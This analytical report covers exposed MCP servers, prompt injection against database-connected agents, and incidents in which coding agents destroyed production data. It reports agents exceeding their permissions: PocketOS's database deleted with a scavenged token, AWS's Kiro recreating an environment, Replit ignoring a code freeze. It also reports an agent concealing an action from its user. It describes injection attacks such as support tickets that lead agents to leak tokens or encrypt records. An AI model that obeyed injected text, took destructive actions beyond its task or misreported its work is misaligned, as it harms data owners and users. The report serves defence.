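**Health records** deserve a separate row because a leaked diagnosis can't be replaced the way a leaked password can, so the damage is hard to undo. The evidence is thin, however. Only UpGuard reports finding actual medical records. TrendAI found three servers with a tool that works with patients' notes, but does not report opening any. Some of the 41 healthcare services Censys found may only look up published drug information.

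Exposed credentials can give an intruder access to other systems. The plain-text keys on the two DBHub systems could have let an intruder into services unrelated to DBHub, even if those services were otherwise well protected. Similarly, Moltbook's private messages contained OpenAI keys, whose owners had trusted that the messages would stay private. OpenAI was not at fault.

TrendAI's 48% figure describes recommendations in the code, not what scanners found on live servers. A plain-text file on a well-protected machine may never cause trouble, but the figure helps explain why an intruder who gets into one connector can often find keys to other systems. TrendAI recommends storing secrets in the cloud provider's secrets manager, where the connector can fetch them when needed and each use is recorded.

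The **ability to change or run things** has the widest range of consequences, from a defaced post to control of a company's cloud account. The serious cases include vulnerabilities that TrendAI disclosed in two unofficial connectors for the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. TrendAI rated them 9.8 out of 10 for severity because they could let an attacker run commands inside the cloud environment. It doesn't say how many of the 1,467 exposed servers ran either connector.

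### How common are dangerous capabilities?

Christiaan Beek, writing as christiaanb33k (2026), in *Everyone Says AI Is Insecure, So I Measured It*, set out to test whether MCP servers are as dangerous as the headlines suggest. Beek collected the code of MCP servers from GitHub, discarded any that failed to start, and classified the rest by what their tools could do. A summary published by Rapid7, which also sells security products, lists six kinds of capability:

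- reading and writing files
- fetching web addresses
- querying databases
- running programs or scripts on the server
- planning and chaining other tools, which the study calls orchestration
- searching data without changing it

The study describes the frequency of file and web access as "medium", orchestration as "occasional", database queries as "low" and running programs as "rare". It gives no counts and doesn't define these terms, so readers can't tell how common each one was.

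Censys's figures fit this order quite well, even though Censys scanned live services and Beek studied code. About 8% of Censys's services offered database access and 5% offered control of a system. Only about 90, or 0.7%, had tools with names that plainly meant running a command. (Censys's count of 687 system-control services is the same number that Padilla gave for command-running tools, but Censys counted services and Padilla counted individual tools.)

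Rapid7 concludes that real deployments of AI tools are "not as reckless as some narratives claim". This is a reasonable correction to the worst headlines, but the study does not measure deployments. It counts a server that one student wrote for a course the same as one that a thousand companies use, and neither has to be on the internet. Beek also suggests that the rarity of command execution may mean that existing defences work better than people think. That doesn't follow, because the rarity reflects what developers wanted to build and doesn't measure how well the remaining servers' defences work.

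Most of the servers looked low-risk individually, but an agent may be connected to several of them, or to one with several capabilities, and the combination can create new risks. In one of Rapid7's examples, database queries combined with orchestration could move records out of a company without attracting notice, and every step might be a permitted action. An organisation that approves connectors one at a time can miss this kind of risk.

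Beek also notes that a tool accepting any web address or file path is much riskier than one that accepts only a choice from a short list. By this measure, DBHub's general query tool is high-risk, while its fixed queries are relatively safe.

### Reachable data and stolen data

UpGuard, Zhou and colleagues, and Wiz all describe data that they themselves could reach. None of them reports that a criminal had taken it, so these cases can't be called thefts, but other people may also have gained access. Two parties independently found Moltbook's database at about the same time, and a third may have found it without reporting it. Owners may not be able to tell whether anyone else got in. A DBHub operator who relied on the built-in list of recent queries would, by default, see only the last 100.

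Better evidence about attackers comes from honeypots, which are decoy servers that researchers leave open to watch who arrives. In 2025 GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, set up three kinds of MCP honeypot. One had no login, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's machine with a key left in view. GreyNoise saw no attacks aimed specifically at MCP, as quoted in mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025).

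By mid-2026, strangers were looking for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. The host received valid requests to open an MCP session from 49 addresses. It also received requests for files where AI coding assistants keep their settings and credentials. Santander Pelaez interprets this as broad scanning by people trying to find exposed agents. Some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to researchers, since Censys and academic teams open sessions in the same way, but a researcher counting servers has little reason to look for credential files.

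Another decoy, which ran without a login from May to July 2026, drew attacks. According to a summary by OffSeq (2026), a site that collects threat reports, about 1,000 sources reached it and 596 of them used MCP. Only 24 exploited it, but they ran 628 commands and tried 248 times to look up stored secrets. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July.

Attackers later tried three credentials stolen from the decoy on a live Amazon cloud account, and used two of them to run AI models. A single decoy cannot show how many real servers have lost data, and this one was probably more attractive to attackers than a typical connector because it offered to run commands.

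## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

A login on the connector stops strangers from querying a database, but many businesses let them write to it by filing support tickets, uploading CVs, or leaving delivery notes. If an AI agent with a valid login later reads one of these records, whoever wrote it may be able to influence what the agent does with its access.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

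A well-written program sends a database a fixed command and passes the customer's text separately, so the database stores the text instead of running it, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent way to keep commands and data apart. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved records into one sequence of text, and the model bases its next action on all of it.

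Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, and model makers can train models to prioritise privileged instructions over it. According to the overview of defences in *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, adaptive attackers may still get past defences that looked effective against a fixed set of attacks. Marking and training make an agent less likely to follow instructions hidden in the text, but neither stops it from using its tools to carry them out if it does.

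The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, the type of fault in the Apache Doris connector. Sending data separately from commands reliably prevents SQL injection, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate the two inside a language model.

### The dangerous combination

Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. This kind of theft fails if any one of these is missing. Hostile text cannot make an agent leak private data it cannot access, and an agent with no way to communicate externally may obey the text but cannot send the data to the attacker.

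Of the three ingredients, the channel for sending data out is the hardest to recognise. A tool that can load an image from a web address can leak data in that address, and so can a link that the user clicks. An email tool can supply all three ingredients by itself, because anyone can send it a message, the inbox is private, and the agent can reply. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, and noted that vendors usually fixed the vulnerability by closing the channel. A vendor can close the channel in its own product, but not for a user who connects several MCP servers from different suppliers.

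Willison's rule covers data theft, but an agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to delete records can do serious damage even if it cannot send data out.

### The Supabase support ticket

In 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed that a single connector could give an agent access to private data, expose it to untrusted text and let it send the data out. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the demonstration. A developer stores customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, connects it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asks the agent to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains instructions to the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens and copies its contents into the ticket as a new message, where the customer who filed the ticket can read them.

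The developer's request was routine and the agent's login was genuine. But the agent used a database account that bypasses row-level security, so it could read the tokens as easily as the tickets. It could also write to the ticket thread, so it could leak the tokens there.

Supabase replied in September 2025, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the case is a demonstration and not a known theft. The company also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the connector had run with higher privileges in this case. That distinction helps an engineer find the fault, but the tokens would still have been exposed.

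In the rest of the reply, bilharmer admits to having first wanted to dispute how General Analysis set up the server, before accepting that many people who build software with AI work directly on their production databases and have no security team. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and experimented with a second model to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. The post's main advice is "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." It recommends development databases, staging copies or anonymised data instead.

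This is good advice, but many organisations will find it hard to follow because live data is often the reason they want an agent. A regularly refreshed copy without names or credentials would be enough for many reporting tasks, such as counting late orders, but not for an agent that has to answer a particular customer.

Supabase had already introduced a read-only mode, a setting that limits the agent to one project, and switches to turn off groups of tools. It also planned narrower access tokens and a "production mode" that would restrict risky actions when real customer data was involved. Supabase currently recommends read-only mode by default, but the operator still has to select it.

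Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Willison therefore described it as removing one of the three ingredients. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode. Both positions are reasonable, because the mode prevents the agent from leaking data through the database, but the same agent may have a web browser or an email connector through which it could still leak data.

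### Three demonstrations by TrendAI

TrendAI published a three-part series on database-connected agents between May and August 2026. In the first part, Park (2026), in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, introduced three attacks:

- A support ticket led an agent to post authentication tokens from a database in a public comment thread. The agent's connector was supposed to be read-only, but a flaw in its code allowed writing. Users had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times.
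- A ticket led an agent that sorts support requests to encrypt every customer's email address with a key known only to the attacker. This is ransomware without any malicious program, and it needed no channel outward.
- Hidden text in a passport image led an identity-checking agent to reveal other customers' records.

These were demonstrations, and TrendAI reports no victims. The download count is weak evidence of how many organisations ran the connector with an agent on production data. TrendAI sells security products, and its subtitle, "Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised", goes well beyond its evidence.

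Park says the passport attack was reproduced across 13 frontier models, but the caption to the results reads "full or partial success against nearly every vendor", which is a weaker claim. The encryption attack worked on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. All six are now old, so these results are poor evidence for TrendAI's view that newer models will not solve the problem.

In the encryption case, the agent told its user that it had updated the ticket's priority but did not mention that it had encrypted the email addresses. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* recommends showing the human reviewer the actual database command and the number of rows affected, because hostile text that controls the agent's actions can also control its summary of them. It also recommends asking for approval only rarely, so that reviewers keep reading the requests.

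### How often current models resist

Published attack success rates range from zero to almost half. Much of this variation arises because the tests differ in how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts they allow and what counts as success.

#### People attacking models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers included government institutes, several of the models' developers, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Each participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

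Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents took the harmful action more often, about 16% of the time for Gemini, but many of those attempts failed because the agent's final answer revealed them. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini in all 37.

The attackers had an advantage over real ones because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. But the count of attempts includes rough drafts that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers the success rate. In a Gray Swan benchmark that used only strong attacks, the success rate of a single attack on the same model, Opus 4.5, was 4.7%, about nine times the competition rate, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

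#### Fixed attacks

Other researchers run the same attacks on many models, which makes the models easier to compare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tested the company's own model, Beam, and ten others. In every attacked run, a tool's output contained a fake message from the user asking the agent to do something for the attacker first. On two sets of simulated tasks, the attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against three of the models, 3.1% and 3.6% of the time against Beam, and 43.4% and 45.4% of the time against the weakest model.

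A short standing instruction to treat tool output as data cut the weakest model's rates to 1.1% and 4.6%, without reducing how many ordinary tasks it completed. Operators should use such an instruction, but this test used a fixed attack that its author could not revise in response. In a separate test, an automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Reflection AI reports that individual attempts on Beam rarely worked, but persistent search could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

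*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it tested. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A model can also have a low rate because it is less capable, not because it resists attacks better. Reflection AI makes this point about a model in its own test that completed few tasks even without an attack.

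#### The newest models

Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting hidden instructions. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

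The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's tests of web-browsing agents. That is too few scenarios to establish immunity. Even if they were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of such situations. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

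Two later releases continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model was the company's most robust to date on the external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

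PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of long business tasks, reports that attacks still succeed against frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from such findings.

### From one attack to thousands of records

Suppose a company's agent reads 5,000 support tickets a month, and 100 of them contain a competent attack. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is 100 in this example.

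| Number of attacks | Each succeeds 0.2% of the time | Each succeeds 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 18% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99% |

At 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5, the company has an 18% chance of at least one successful attack in the month. One may be enough, because a single query can copy a whole table. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 attacks, each attack's success rate would have to be about 0.001%, 200 times lower than the rate for Opus 5.

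The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. For Opus 5, the formula gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the benchmark measured 2.0%. The gap widens with more attempts. Using the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5, the formula gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, while The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%.

The likely reason is that a model can be almost impossible to mislead in one setting and fairly easy to mislead in another. A hundred more attempts achieve little in the first setting. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk at any one company, whose agent may be much safer or much less safe than average. An attacker who finds a text that works can also send it again or try it elsewhere. In the experiments by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

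Cutting the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.2% is still valuable. It would probably stop most casual attackers, and an agent that only drafts replies for a person to check may need no further protection. But an agent with access to medical records or payment systems needs a defence that works even when the model is fooled.

### Separating instructions from data by design

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a design that accepts that a model may be fooled and limits what can happen next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts:

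1. A privileged model sees only the trusted user's request. It writes a plan, in the form of a short program, before anyone's tickets or emails come into it.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or a summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security rules before allowing it.

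In the Supabase case, the developer's request would produce a plan to fetch the latest tickets and display them. Only the quarantined model would read the hostile ticket, and it could not query the table of tokens. The plan would not include that query either, and nothing in a ticket could add it. If another plan involved both private data and a customer's ticket, a rule could still forbid the interpreter from copying the data into the ticket.

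CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, and it holds only if the rules are correct and the interpreter has no bugs. The quarantined model's answers can still be wrong. For example, a hostile ticket could cause that model to describe an urgent complaint as trivial, giving the developer a misleading summary. If the rules allow the agent to email customers, CaMeL also can't determine whether a particular email should be sent.

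CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its task performance "comparable" to that of an agent without it. How much CaMeL reduces task completion should depend heavily on the work. A request to list late orders is easy to plan in advance, but "Read this customer's email and do what it asks" is not, because the steps depend on text that the planning model must not see. An agent that handles many such requests would have to refuse some of them or ask a person.

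CaMeL also takes engineering work, because somebody has to write the security rules for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that plans written in a restricted form of Python are hard to analyse before they run, which weakens the assurance that data will go only where it should. It suggests building the labels on data into the programming language. CaMeL works with a model whose internals are closed to the user, but the operator must control the software around the model, so a developer who has only connected a code editor to a database can't add it. Supabase therefore recommends it to companies that run the whole system themselves.

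Several other designs put the decision outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent so that the outcome doesn't depend on the model's judgement. According to *CARI*, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data and enforce rules based on the labels. Progent lets developers program limits on an agent's tools, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions separately from one another. VIGIL and AttriGuard check an action the agent proposes, either by validating it before it takes effect or working out whether untrusted text caused it.

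A company can apply the same principle without adopting any of these systems. TrendAI suggests dividing the ticket-sorting job between two agents. The first reads the tickets but cannot change anything, and it can pass on only a ticket number and a priority from 1 to 3. The second can write only that priority to the database. A hostile customer might still get a ticket marked urgent, but cannot send any text to the second agent. This design suits a narrow, repetitive job much better than a general assistant, whose users expect it to pass on more than a number.

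## Permissions wider than the task, and production data destroyed

An agent can destroy a company's data without an attacker's involvement if it guesses wrong about how to fix a routine problem and has permission to act on that guess. Nobody can yet prevent every wrong guess, but an organisation can control what an agent is able to do. In the best-documented cases, the agent had far broader permissions than its task required.

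### How an agent ends up with too much access

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, quotes the rule of least privilege that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, along with their rule that the default should be no access. Coding agents usually start from the opposite default, and once installed can typically use the developer's files, saved credentials and network connections.

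Giving an agent broad permissions is convenient because nobody has to work out in advance what it will need. But a person with broad permissions uses only a few of them on a given day, and usually knows which ones are dangerous. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that with an agent, the surrounding software has the user's privileges while the model picks the files and systems to use them on. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) similarly says that most agents get a tool's full permissions, such as access to every file on the machine, when access to one project folder would be enough.

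An agent can also find a credential that nobody meant it to have. Developers leave tokens in settings files and old scripts, where they may sit harmlessly for years. An agent trying to get past an error may search those files and find a token, which generally works for whoever presents it.

People sometimes create a powerful token without realising it. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a support thread at the cloud hosting company Railway, a user called jjao could not get a token to work and learned that the job needed one covering the whole account. jjao had not known that this differed from a token for a single workspace. The account token solved the problem but was more powerful. Tightening staff permissions later may not help. Railway warns that turning on access groups, which limit the projects people can see, does not change what a workspace token can reach.

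### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which was hosted at Railway. Reports differ on the date, but *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the founder, Crane, confirms it. Crane wrote on a Saturday about the previous afternoon, and placed the deletion one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also gives 24 April.

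The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes these events:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
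4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the platform. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production data.
5. The volume's backups disappeared as well. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

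No MCP server was involved, so requiring a login on a connector would have made no difference. Crane still warns against Railway's own MCP server, arguing that it relies on the same loose permissions. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which is that the server uses short-lived tokens, lets users choose which projects to share, and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". These are real improvements over a token in a file, but the conclusion goes too far, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

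### Were narrower tokens available?

Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning it gives unrestricted administrator access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had several levels of token, the narrowest limited to a single project, and that the PocketOS token was the widest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

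Railway is right about resources and environments, since its *Public API* documentation lists a project token limited to one environment in one project. An older version, *Public API Reference*, already listed three types of token, including one limited to a team. Crane had created the token for Railway's command-line tool, which also accepted project tokens, according to an old forum thread, *Railway CLI account-level API token support (for 1Password Shell Plugin)*.

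Crane is right about operations, since the tokens that customers create in Railway's dashboard all allow the same operations wherever they work. In another thread, mariocodesforfun asked for read-only access and learned that a token should have the same access as the user behind it. Another user later asked for a read-only token, for peace of mind when using AI agents. Railway's OAuth option has finer permissions but is meant for outside applications.

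Limiting which operations a token can perform probably matters more in this case. If the domains belonged to production services, as custom domains usually do, even a project token would have needed access to production. It might also have been able to delete the production volume, though it is unclear from either account whether project tokens allow this. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the volume.

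### The missing backups

Crane says Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure.

Both descriptions can be true, because a copy that only Railway's engineers can retrieve doesn't help a customer who needs it on Saturday morning. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

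On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery used a copy that PocketOS does not seem to have known about. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. PocketOS therefore lost several days and a good deal of work, but apparently no data.

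### Where the chain could have broken

| Link | Control that would have broken it | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| A staging job could affect production | Separate accounts for staging and production, with no shared credentials | PocketOS |
| The agent tried to fix the mismatch itself | Human approval before any command that changes an outside service | PocketOS, Cursor |
| A working token was in an unrelated file | A secrets manager, or credentials that expire after each job | PocketOS |
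| A token for managing domains could delete storage | Tokens limited by operation | Railway |
| One request destroyed live data at once | Soft delete | Railway |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Copies under separate credentials, with regular test restores | PocketOS, Railway |

Railway already had a soft delete, but only in its dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion. After the incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make each token's scope clearer and now tells developers to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job".

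The new delay would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes. It could be too short for a database that nobody uses at weekends. If an agent deletes one at five o'clock on a Friday, the delay ends at five on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Delaying the deletion of a volume also doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to the database and deletes records inside it.

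Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Confirmation by text message or email might work, provided the agent can't read the messages. Typing the volume's name, which Crane also suggests, would not work, because an agent can type a name. Any confirmation would also interrupt automated scripts that legitimately delete things through Railway's API. A delay lets those scripts keep running, so it was probably easier to introduce quickly.

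### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated the principles it was given. Crane presents this as a written confession, and many readers probably took it as one.

The reply is text that a language model generated in answer to an accusing question. The model was probably working from a record of the session that included its instructions and the deletion, and an apology listing broken rules is a natural continuation of such a record. A model given a log of another program's actions could write much the same apology. The reply is therefore not evidence of a motive, or even of what led to the request.

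Investigators can still check parts of the reply. Crane says the rules it quotes are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, which suggests that those rules were in place. The reply also raises the possibility that staging and production shared a volume. Railway's records should show whether they did, but neither account settles the question.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

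In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder summarised the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. The interruption led to a public argument about whether to blame the agent or the person using it.

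Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

The two accounts agree more than Amazon's tone suggests, because Amazon did not deny that an agent took part. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but did not explain why this had not prevented the interruption.

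They disagree more sharply about a second incident, which Amazon employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. An internal system may therefore have failed, but the public evidence does not establish whether one did.

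### "User error" and "agent error"

If the Financial Times described Kiro's actions correctly, the interruption required both the engineer's extra permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment. With only the expected permissions, the agent's attempt would presumably have failed, and if the agent had chosen a smaller repair, the extra permissions would have done no harm that day. Amazon's statement treats the two explanations as alternatives, but establishing one does not rule out the other.

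The explanations conflict on the narrower question of whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have been less likely to delete the environment. Amazon says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work, which is true but doesn't show how often people make this mistake. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the coverage includes no figures. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% weekly use of Kiro. With that much use, agents would be involved in some outages even if they made no more mistakes than people.

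Both labels also serve the interests of those who use them. Amazon sells Kiro, so "user error" protects its product. Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length but says little about PocketOS's decision to keep a working token in a file.

Peer review helps under either label, because the reviewer can reject a destructive change no matter who proposed it. The reviewer needs to see the commands and not only the agent's summary, as TrendAI's encryption demonstration showed.

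### Replit in 2025, and a similar report in 2026

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted production data belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 1,200 records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing.

According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit then separated development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation was probably the most important change, because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze and users do not have to remember to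 turn it on.

A year later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. This is one developer's account, so it is much weaker evidence than the Replit case, which the company's chief executive confirmed. But it suggests that newer models can still make this mistake.

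### A Swedish television season

In October 2026 many news sites reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The claim came from unnamed sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" at the time but did not know of any AI involvement. Its headline still stated the deletion by an agent as fact, whereas TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* attributed the claim to Aftonbladet's sources.

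TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

The loss is therefore confirmed, but there is no confirmation that an agent caused it. TV4 has not published technical evidence, and a production that had mishandled an agent might prefer to call it human error. Even so, a named executive describing the result of an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and the case should not count as damage by an AI agent unless new evidence emerges. The first version of the story has persisted even in coverage that includes TV4's explanation. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the explanation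 of human error under the headline, then tells the story as if an agent had done it.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Attempts to count such incidents also draw on press reports like these. The largest attempt is by Cyera, a data-security company. Its researchers gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions among practitioners (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*). They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

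The most common type of damage in the collection is deletion of data or code, with 65 incidents. Other types include service interruptions, falsified records and runaway bills, three of which came to $47,000 each.

These numbers should be treated with caution. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a total of 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some entries rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub, and some have little to do with an agent's actions. For example, an AI customer-service system at Sears exposed customer records through a publicly accessible database or API. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane had announced the recovery a month before the study appeared.

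Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents destroy data. That would also require knowing how many agents were working on production systems and for how long, and Cyera has no such figure. Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December. More agents, greater press interest or worse behaviour could each explain that pattern. Under-reporting lowers the count, because a company that quietly restores its data has little reason to tell anyone.

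Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is also part of a series promoting the company's own product, Agent Guardian, which it launched at a security conference in the summer.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS and Lemkin had both given their agents written instructions that should have prevented the damage. Such instructions make some actions less likely but not impossible, whereas a limit enforced by ordinary software blocks a forbidden request, whatever led the model to make it.

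Written rules also have gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to Crane forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible person would see that the rule's purpose covers both, but the rule could prevent the deletion only if the model saw that too. A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion however the model interpreted the rule.

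To measure how much instructions help, Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios in which a harmless request could lead an agent to do more than the user wanted, and ran them about 7,500 times on four coding agents with six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents shown in that example deleted the credentials.

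In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, the researchers ran one of the agents, Claude Code, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. The agent overstepped in 16% to 21% of runs without the paragraph, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4% with it. Stating the scope is clearly worth the effort, but the benefit may be smaller in general. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for one model shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3.

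The software around the model made a larger difference. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Stopping to ask did not seem to reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks.

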